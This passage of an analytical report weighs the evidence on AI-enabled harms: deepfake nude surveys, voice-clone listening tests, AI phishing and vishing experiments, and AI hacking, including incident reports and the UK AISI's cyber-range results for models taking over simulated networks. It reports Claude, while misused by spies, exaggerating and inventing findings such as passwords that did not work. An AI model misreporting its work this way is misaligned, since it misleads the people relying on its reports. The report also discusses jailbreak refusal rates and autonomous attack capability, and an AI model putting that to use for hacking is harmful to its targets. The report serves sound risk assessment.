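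Other surveys used different questions. Common Sense Media (2026) cites a finding that 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone associated with their school. One incident in a school of 1,000 could lead hundreds of students to say yes. In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were a minor, according to beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The gap between 4% and 20% could reflect real differences between countries or differences in question wording and recruitment.

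Even the lowest of these rates, 4%, would mean more than 800,000 victims among the about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. Few of these cases would appear in official counts. Only 21% of the 82 victims in Thorn's first survey said they had reported the person to the police, although 53% of the respondents who weren't victims expected that they would. Surveys also can't count victims who never learn that an image exists.

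## Listening tests and scam experiments with cloned voices

Researchers have tested voice clones much more thoroughly than nudifiers, because they can clone a volunteer's voice and ask listeners what they hear, while a nudifier is hard to test without making a nude image of somebody. However, the best-known claim about voice clones, that three seconds of audio are enough for a convincing copy, does not come from a listening test.

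### The three-second claim

The claim has been used as a warning about scams since May 2023, when McAfee included it in the press release where it also reported that one in four adults had been affected. McAfee's researchers had used a free online tool to copy a colleague's voice from three to four seconds of speech, and they estimated that the result was an "85% match".

McAfee's researchers produced the 85% figure by rating the clones themselves, without an instrument or a panel of listeners. According to the notes at the end of the company's report, they counted 60–85% likeness as medium and 85% or more as high, and also considered whether the pace, breathing and stutters sounded natural. An 85% match therefore means that they put the clone on the border between medium and high. It doesn't mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners, or that anybody outside the company heard it.

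Later publications have given the number more authority than it had. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) presents it as the finding of "another experiment", next to a peer-reviewed listening study. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) says that cloning needed "a decent audio sample" in 2023 but that three seconds are enough today, although McAfee had already given the three-second figure in 2023. A commentary in Fortune (2025) goes further and says that cloning from a few seconds of audio has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold".

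Cloning programs can work from a short clip because the part that generates speech, the decoder, has already learned from other people's recordings how speech works in general. It needs the clip only for what is particular to the new voice. Another part, the encoder, turns the clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds but not what it said. The decoder can then generate speech from any text, using the embedding to make it sound more like that speaker. A few seconds of audio contain little of what is particular to a voice, and McAfee's researchers found that people with an unusual pace or rhythm were harder to copy.

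Embeddings also allow a more objective match score than McAfee's. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the embeddings of two recordings, software usually compares them by their cosine similarity:

$$c = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. This score is an imperfect guide to what people hear. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared eleven speech models with human listeners, and the best model accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments.

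### Whose voice is it?

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in 83% of pairs, compared with 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

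Tang and Groh ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners, using clones of 100 celebrities made by a different company. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as its source 59% of the time. They matched two real recordings of the same celebrity only 69% of the time, probably because the recordings came from different interviews. In both tests, listeners accepted a clone roughly five-sixths as often as a genuine recording.

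Scammers used human voices before cloning was available, so it is more useful to compare a clone with another person's voice. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook one celebrity for another of the same sex, age group and speech background 26% of the time. By this measure, a clone is much more convincing than a stranger's voice. But the celebrities weren't trying to imitate each other, and a young man sobbing "Grandma, it's me" over a bad phone line might fool listeners more than 26% of the time.

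### Is it a human voice?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. The participants correctly labeled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Clones did better in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged only about 40% of ElevenLabs voices that weren't copied from anyone to be human.

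Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. The results are easier to compare as the share of clips that listeners took for human:

| Test | Speech used for each clone | AI voices | Real voices |
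|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Two short recordings | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | About 4 minutes | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment | About 4 minutes | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | – | 39% | 64% |

Lavan's clones may have done better because the software had minutes of speech to work from. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real and fake clips, which took away sounds that help people recognise a human. In Barrington's test, the six recordings that every listener got right were all real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and "ums".

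These results support the "indistinguishable threshold" for short, clean sentences read from a script. None of the three teams set out to test clones made from three seconds of audio, so the results don't support the claim for those clones. They are also weak evidence about long, spontaneous speech. Barrington's listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, and in a small follow-up their median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is the basis for Barrington and colleagues' sensible suggestion to keep a suspicious caller talking and ask open-ended questions. Better software may already have weakened this defence, since both Barrington and Lavan tested clones from 2024.

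Müller and Choong conclude from their game that people increasingly distrust real speech. Their players accepted 64.1% of real clips, compared with 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while catching about as many fakes. Lavan's experiments suggest another explanation. Listeners accepted the same 40 human recordings 81% of the time when the fakes were generic AI voices, but 62% when the fakes were clones. Convincing fakes seem to make people second-guess the real voices they hear in the same session. The fall since 2021 could therefore be due to better fakes in the newer game. It could also reflect the real clips, which came from different collections.

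### Phones, distraction and familiar voices

Listeners in these studies sit at a computer and know what to listen for. Someone who answers a scam call is busy and perhaps frightened, and the phone line may hide a clone's flaws. But the scammer has to keep up a conversation, and the victim knows the real voice well.

Researchers have tested these conditions only piecemeal. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams and could tell human from AI only 37.5% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that something about the particular voices misled people, and the experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones, and the listeners could not reply to them.

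Distraction may impair people's ability to detect cloned voices less than expected. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did a light memory task while trying to detect cloned newsreader voices. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and watching related news footage made them more accurate. Neither distraction closely resembles a scam call in which the listener is told that their son is in jail.

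Gohsen and colleagues also reviewed 12 earlier listening studies. Five of them found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and several others found lower accuracy. In the study closest to the family scam, participants recognised the clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. They chose from five answers, including "no idea", so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports that some people who heard clones of a lecturer or of online personalities they followed found them artificial, though it didn't test detection. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which parents answer a phone call from a clone of their own child's voice.

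Researchers have used the most realistic phone calls so far to test automatic detectors, not to find out whom people believe. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), 80 people acted out honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre with ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. The resulting 2,263 segments show that cloned and synthetic voices can be used over ordinary phones.

### Why most alarms are false

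Suppose a listener catches 60% of fake voices and wrongly flags 40% of real ones, which is close to the results for commercial systems. Suppose also that one call in 1,000 uses a fake voice. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and the listener catches 60 of them. The other 99,900 are real, and the listener flags 39,960. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{60}{60+39{,}960} \approx 0.0015$$

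or about one in 667. Before the alarm, the chance that the call was fake was one in 1,000, so the listener's suspicion has added very little.

Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time. If it made errors equally often on real and fake voices, then in 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, it would raise about 5,500 false alarms and 95 correct ones, so one alarm in 59 would be right. That is much better than human listeners would do, but too unreliable to justify hanging up.

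A call from a "grandson" who needs money is suspicious regardless of how the voice sounds. If one in five such calls used a cloned voice, a listener's judgment that the voice was fake would raise the probability of a clone from 20% to 27%. Hanging up and calling the grandson would show whether he had made the call.

These error rates also make survey answers and crime complaints less reliable as evidence that a voice was cloned. People who were listening carefully for AI called about a third of real voices fake. Victims who aren't thinking about AI during the call will probably make that mistake less often.

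### What stops someone from cloning a stranger

In March 2025 the American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports tested whether six popular voice-cloning services would copy a person's voice without consent. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four lacked basic protections. The testers used existing audio of a colleague, and ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only made them tick a box or give a similar assurance that they had the right to clone it (IT Brew, 2025). Descript made users record a consent statement, which the testers considered easy to get around. Resemble AI's protections were also somewhat better, but not reliable.

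This is good evidence that clones of other people were easy to get, but it doesn't show how many customers wanted them for fraud. More than a year later, a complaint to US regulators alleged that Speechify still had "virtually no meaningful safeguards", according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The federation also cites the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impersonation scams in 2025. That figure covers every kind of impersonation scam, including text messages and calls in the scammer's own voice that claim to be from the tax office.

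### Do people comply?

A convincing voice is only useful to a criminal if it changes what the victim does. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), in which an AI system phoned 240 people and held a live conversation with each. (Vishing is phishing by voice.) The participants played employees of a fictitious company and had both secret and public information about it. Overall, 52% gave away secrets, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest one. Each success cost the researchers between $0.50 and $1.16.

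The four groups differed in how much they knew about the danger, so the experiment measures how well warnings work. Measuring uplift would have required a control group of human callers with the same goals. Without one, it is unclear whether a practised swindler would do better or worse than 52%. The participants also had nothing of their own to lose, and the callers used stock voices, so the experiment did not test how much sounding like someone's boss helps.

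An experiment with phishing emails had the missing control. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups and counted how many clicked a link:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
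| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with human help | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as 350% better than the control, which was spam. That is an uplift ratio of 54/12, or 4.5. Compared with the experts, the ratio is exactly 1. Which ratio applies depends on whether the criminal would otherwise have sent spam or hired an expert.

The tie with the experts is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. One click changes a group's result by four percentage points, and the true rates could easily differ by 20 points. The AI also researched each recipient and wrote a separate email, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. A human who spent as long on each recipient might have beaten the AI.

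AI helps here mainly by saving time. Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, because researching targets costs so little. That would increase the volume of phishing, not the persuasiveness of each email. The estimate is also based on clicks by people who had signed up to receive targeted emails, and a click is several steps away from a theft. Still, the result shows how quickly the tools improved, since the dark AI emails from 2023 that Lin and colleagues tested were easier to recognise than older phishing.

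### The Arup loss

Experiments can show that a crime is possible, but showing that it happened requires evidence from a particular case. In the most famous case, the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in January 2024. Fortune (2024) describes an employee in Hong Kong who joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to the fraudsters.

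Police said in February 2024 that the scammers had recorded the deepfake videos in advance, though many retellings suggest a live conversation. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), a senior officer explained that the scammers had taken video and audio of their targets from YouTube and imitated the voices with deepfake technology. The Standard reports that the "CFO" mostly gave instructions and then ended the meeting in a hurry. The fraudsters made contact by email and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

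The public evidence that they used AI is weaker than the case's fame suggests. The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) cites the public broadcaster, which quoted the same officer as "speculating" about AI. Four months later, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, said only that the police "believed" the fraudsters had generated the video from public clips. It mentions no seized software or forensic analysis. The police's explanation is still plausible, because public clips of the CFO would not have contained instructions for secret transfers. Somebody must have altered or dubbed the clips, or made new footage.

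The video may also have been decisive, because the employee was suspicious at first. Arup is therefore a probable case of AI-assisted fraud, but it is not evidence that criminals in early 2024 could impersonate a room full of executives live.

It was one of few known cases in Hong Kong. The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in the first quarter of 2024. The police had recorded one deepfake fraud case in that quarter and three since the start of 2023. A later reply by the Hong Kong government gives three cases for January to November 2024. The number of known crimes hardly changed, though the study may have counted blocked attempts that nobody reported to the police.

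### A kidnapping that did not happen

In the best-known family-emergency call, a fake kidnapping from 2023, a caller demanded a ransom for a girl. Her mother later said that what she heard was "completely her voice" and had "her inflection". McAfee's report presents the case as an example of AI voice cloning, but its only evidence is that the mother recognized the voice.

A mother's identification of her daughter's voice is better evidence than a stranger's, because people match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones. But this mother had just been told that her daughter was in danger. No experiment has measured how often frightened parents are equally certain about a human impostor, so we don't know how much her certainty proves. Such mistakes must happen fairly often, because impostors were collecting money from grandparents long before voice cloning.

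### When nobody recorded the call

A good reply to this scepticism is that victims rarely record their calls, so we should expect to find no proof even if clones are common. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices during a call, points out that a scam call happens live, and the money would be gone before anyone could analyse a recording. Barrington and colleagues add that checking every call as it happens would raise privacy problems.

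The reply is right that a missing recording doesn't count against the use of a clone. It doesn't count in favour of one either, because a call from a human impostor would leave no recording just as often:

$$\frac{P(\text{no recording}\mid\text{clone})}{P(\text{no recording}\mid\text{human impostor})} \approx 1$$

The search for a recording therefore doesn't change the probability that the caller used a clone. An investigator can list such a case as possible but has no grounds to include it in a count of AI crimes.

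A call that leaves traces can provide proof that the voice was cloned. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a 40-second message in which President Biden seemed to tell them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues name the consultant behind it, the magician he paid $150 to make the audio, and the tool used, ElevenLabs. Voicemails, seized computers and the records of cloning companies could provide similar evidence in fraud cases.

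Companies that record their customers' calls could also search the recordings systematically for cloned voices. According to the commentary in Fortune, some large retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. But such a count needs checking by hand. A retailer with 20,000 genuine calls a day and a detector that wrongly flags 5.5% of them would count 1,100 AI calls even if it received none.

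## Incident reports and machine tests of AI hacking

Reports of AI-assisted hacking should be easier to check than stories about cloned voices, because a network break-in usually leaves files and logs that analysts can examine afterwards, while a scam call seldom leaves a recording. Even so, three well-known reports from the second half of 2025 misled many readers, some into thinking that AI had transformed hacking and others into thinking that the whole subject was hype.

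### The ransomware that nobody used

In late August 2025 the security company ESET reported the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a language model to write some of its code as it ran. ESET (2025) found that it could copy and lock files, and that its makers had apparently planned but not finished a function for destroying them.

PromptLock had no victims. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, built it with colleagues to show that language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, where ESET's researchers found it. A university spokesperson gave this account to Tom's Hardware for its article *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*.

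In its original press release, ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept but added that the threat was "very real". On 3 September ESET updated its announcement to mention the university study, but maintained that it had found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is true only if the term "ransomware" covers programs that no one has yet used to demand a ransom.

The correction could mislead too, by leading readers to dismiss PromptLock as "just" a research project. Tom's Hardware also reported that the malware worked, so the discovery was decent evidence of capability but not of prevalence. The OECD's database entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), accurately recorded a prototype that had caused no harm but might be a sign of attacks to come.

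### Malware that consults a language model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* went further, stating that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" but were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. It called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) described two of the programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, which consult a language model during an attack and change their behaviour.

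Google said that PromptFlux could not hack into systems on its own, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*. But Google had observed APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, using PromptSteal in Ukraine to collect and steal information from computers.

The Axios headline was therefore true, since one spy service's use of one program shows that such malware exists outside laboratories. But that one case is weak evidence of a new phase. For decades, spies have had programs that search a computer and steal files, and nobody seems to have published a comparison showing that PromptSteal took more or went unnoticed for longer. A program that relies on somebody else's language model also has a weakness that older malware lacks, because the company running the model can cut off its access.

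Google's next report, the Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), made more modest claims. Published in February, it covered the last quarter of 2025 and described "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware, along with early indicators and proofs of concept. Google's report three months earlier had claimed that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains.

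### A spying campaign said to be 80 to 90% automated

A week after Google's November report, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

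Security researchers objected that they could not check any of this. Companies that expose a hacking campaign normally publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so others can search their own networks for the same intruders. Anthropic published none and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, who had strongly criticized MIT's ransomware paper two weeks earlier, was among those who complained about the missing indicators. He also pointed out that the attackers had relied on widely available tools that defenders already knew how to detect. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, asked why attackers would get so much more out of the models than everyone else.

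Anthropic itself gave some of the best reasons for caution. It said Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also had to correct its announcement within a day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

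The critics were right that outsiders had little evidence of who the attackers were or what damage they did. They had a weaker case for doubting that Claude did the hacking, because Anthropic had records of what the users typed and what Claude did in response. Hardly any other report of AI-assisted crime rests on such direct evidence, though only Anthropic could inspect it. Anthropic also had mixed motives, since it was advertising Claude's power and its own vigilance while admitting that spies had misused its product for weeks.

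Even if Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, that figure doesn't measure uplift, because hackers automated much of their work long before language models. If people would otherwise have done all the work by hand, reducing their share to between 10% and 20% would let the same team run five to ten times as many campaigns. If ordinary software already did 60% of the work, the human share would have fallen from 40% to between 10% and 20%, and the team could run only two to four times as many campaigns, or fewer once someone had checked Claude's false reports.

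### What a cyber range measures

Incident reports cover only the attacks that someone caught, and only the details they chose to publish. A laboratory can avoid both problems by having a model attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, and recording how far it gets. The range has its own computers, accounts and security settings, and a successful attack harms nobody.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had earlier relied on capture-the-flag challenges, which require a model to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. But each challenge tests only one skill, while an attack on a company involves dozens of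 steps across many machines.

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack the equipment.

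The results then improved quickly:

| Reported | Model | Range | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
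| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With 3 successes in only 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the rise from 3 to 6 successes between April and May could be luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays a different objection from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's result of 3 out of 10 for each model is consistent with this. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's model was not unique, but it is hardly reassuring, because it means that two companies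 had models that could take over a small, weakly defended network on their own.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. AISI had deliberately left a way in for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a weakness the designers did not know about.

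AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost about $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and about $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also observed both models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

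Several headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly criticises this as comparing the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. No human team attacked Zero Energy, so nobody can say how much faster or cheaper the models were than people. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, AISI tested the AI-only group but neither of the groups that include people.

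The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July and which failed every time, makes progress look more sudden than it was. An attack in many steps fails if any essential step fails. If a model completes each of $k$ steps with probability $q$ and gets only one try at each, its chance of finishing is

$$P = q^k$$

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish 72% of the time. This calculation is rough because real models can retry a failed step, but it shows how a moderate gain in reliability can turn near-constant failure into regular success. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

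Tests with many separate tasks show a large but less abrupt improvement. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Old benchmarks are less informative about how a model will do against newly disclosed flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with security flaws from the previous three months. The model may have read about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

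### From the range to a real company

A success rate of 12 in 12 is impressive even with so few runs. If the true rate were below 78%, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so any accidental weakness in its design would have been there every time. GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy reliably, but the runs don't measure what share of real companies it could break into.

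AISI made at least one mistake in configuring the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker who already has a foothold. Getting that foothold can be much of the difficulty of a real attack, though companies often lose passwords, so many real attackers do start from inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

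The lack of defenders probably matters more. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders and throwing them out, and the earlier ranges did not even have strong controls. A median run of 15 hours gives a security team a long time to notice. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of spotting the intruder in each hour. The chance of going unnoticed for 15.4 hours would be

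$$0.9^{15.4} \approx 0.20$$

so a perfect score could fall to about 20%. With no night shift it would fall less, and a model trained or told to be quiet might do better. AISI's test measured none of this, and the institute says so.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse to help with hacking, so its results overstate what a member of the public could do with the released product. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test with jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is not the share of attacks prevented, because an attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying, while one who needs the model's help for 15 hours has to get past the safeguards repeatedly without the company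 closing the account.

Testing without safeguards is still the right way to find out what the model itself can do. Safeguards can fail, thieves can steal a model, and developers of open models can't enforce safeguards. If open models reach the same level, anyone will be able to run a model with the capability AISI measured.

Some other conditions made the test harder than a real attack, or at least different from one. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which fairly describes the models' capability, since nobody has shown that they had reached their limit. The results don't set a minimum for success against real companies, because a defended network could easily bring the rate below 12 in 12.

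The cost may matter more than the success rate. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra would meet most of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's conditions for widespread misuse, since an attacker could afford many targets and would have to supply only a high-level goal. If one company in 100 were as vulnerable as Zero Energy, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend about $17,000 on computing per break-in, which a ransomware gang could afford. It is still unclear whether the model would also get past existing defences, because the range did not include the people who make up much of a company's defence.

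The NCSC responded to the results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Responding that quickly is reasonable because companies take months to carry out the agency's advice, as long as nobody mistakes the response for a report of real attacks with these models.

### A marked rise

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although AI was helping companies find more weaknesses and its experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

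The two statements could both be true. Victims often discover and report a break-in weeks after it happens, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible in early November. The NCSC may also have been talking about different things, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more weaknesses overall.

The NCSC's description of the attacks was much less dramatic than the range results. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers were using automated tools made for security testers, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, but worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little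 to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect.

The NCSC nonetheless called this "an uplift in capability". It mostly described volume uplift, since an attacker who can check a thousand companies for a forgotten password will break into more of them even if each attempt is no more sophisticated than before. This also means the autumn's attacks were not Zero Energy in the wild. Criminals didn't need a model capable of original research while so many companies still had old weaknesses.

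One of these tools was free, so nobody had to sell it, which shows why criminal forums gave little warning. Hughes and colleagues had taken the lack of a market for AI that runs attacks as a sign that the gains were small. According to ThreatRoundup (2026), the tool came out in July and attackers were misusing it within weeks. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub disappeared on 8 October, but the tool clearly remained in use. A search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the number is not a count of attackers.

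The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines far cleverer than people. The FBI changed its term because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

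The FBI named no victims and gave no count. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These agencies investigate incidents and can look for traces of particular tools in a victim's logs, so their attributions deserve more trust than labels based on whether a complaint mentions AI. But "numerous" and "marked" can't be compared with last year's figures or with each other.

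### Japan's breach reports

Japan has numbers. Its privacy regulator counts reports from businesses whose personal data may have leaked through unauthorised access. The table in Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives these totals; the daily rates follow from them:

| Month of report, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
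|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) cites the news agency Kyodo for the 2,094 reports since April, already far more than the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. Four of the six leaks that affected more than 10 million people each also appeared in the October figures. The often-quoted total of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population because it counts people once for each leak that affected them.

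The reports have a similar problem, because a contractor that handles data for other businesses and its client may both report the same event, the regulator notes. The first 16 days of October brought 668 more reports than the approximately 162 expected at September's rate. If one hacked contractor and its 300 clients all filed reports, that break-in would account for 301, or nearly half of the excess. The headline *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such break-ins are happening. The regulator also counts a breach in the month when the report arrives, which may be later than the attack, and warns that its figures are preliminary. The figures omit breaches at banks and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere.

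The table has no column for AI. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", and the timing fits what the British and American agencies saw. That agreement is some evidence of AI use, but news about AI attacks may also have led officials and journalists in all three countries to suspect AI sooner. The Japanese count is still the most useful of the three for judging harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI. Reported breaches rose steeply, but measuring how much of the rise came from AI would require investigators to examine a sample of the break-ins, with duplicate reports removed.

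### A week of outages

The Associated Press reported in November, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, that the government and the affected companies had no evidence that a series of outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. By the middle of the month, many people were ready to blame AI for any computer failure.

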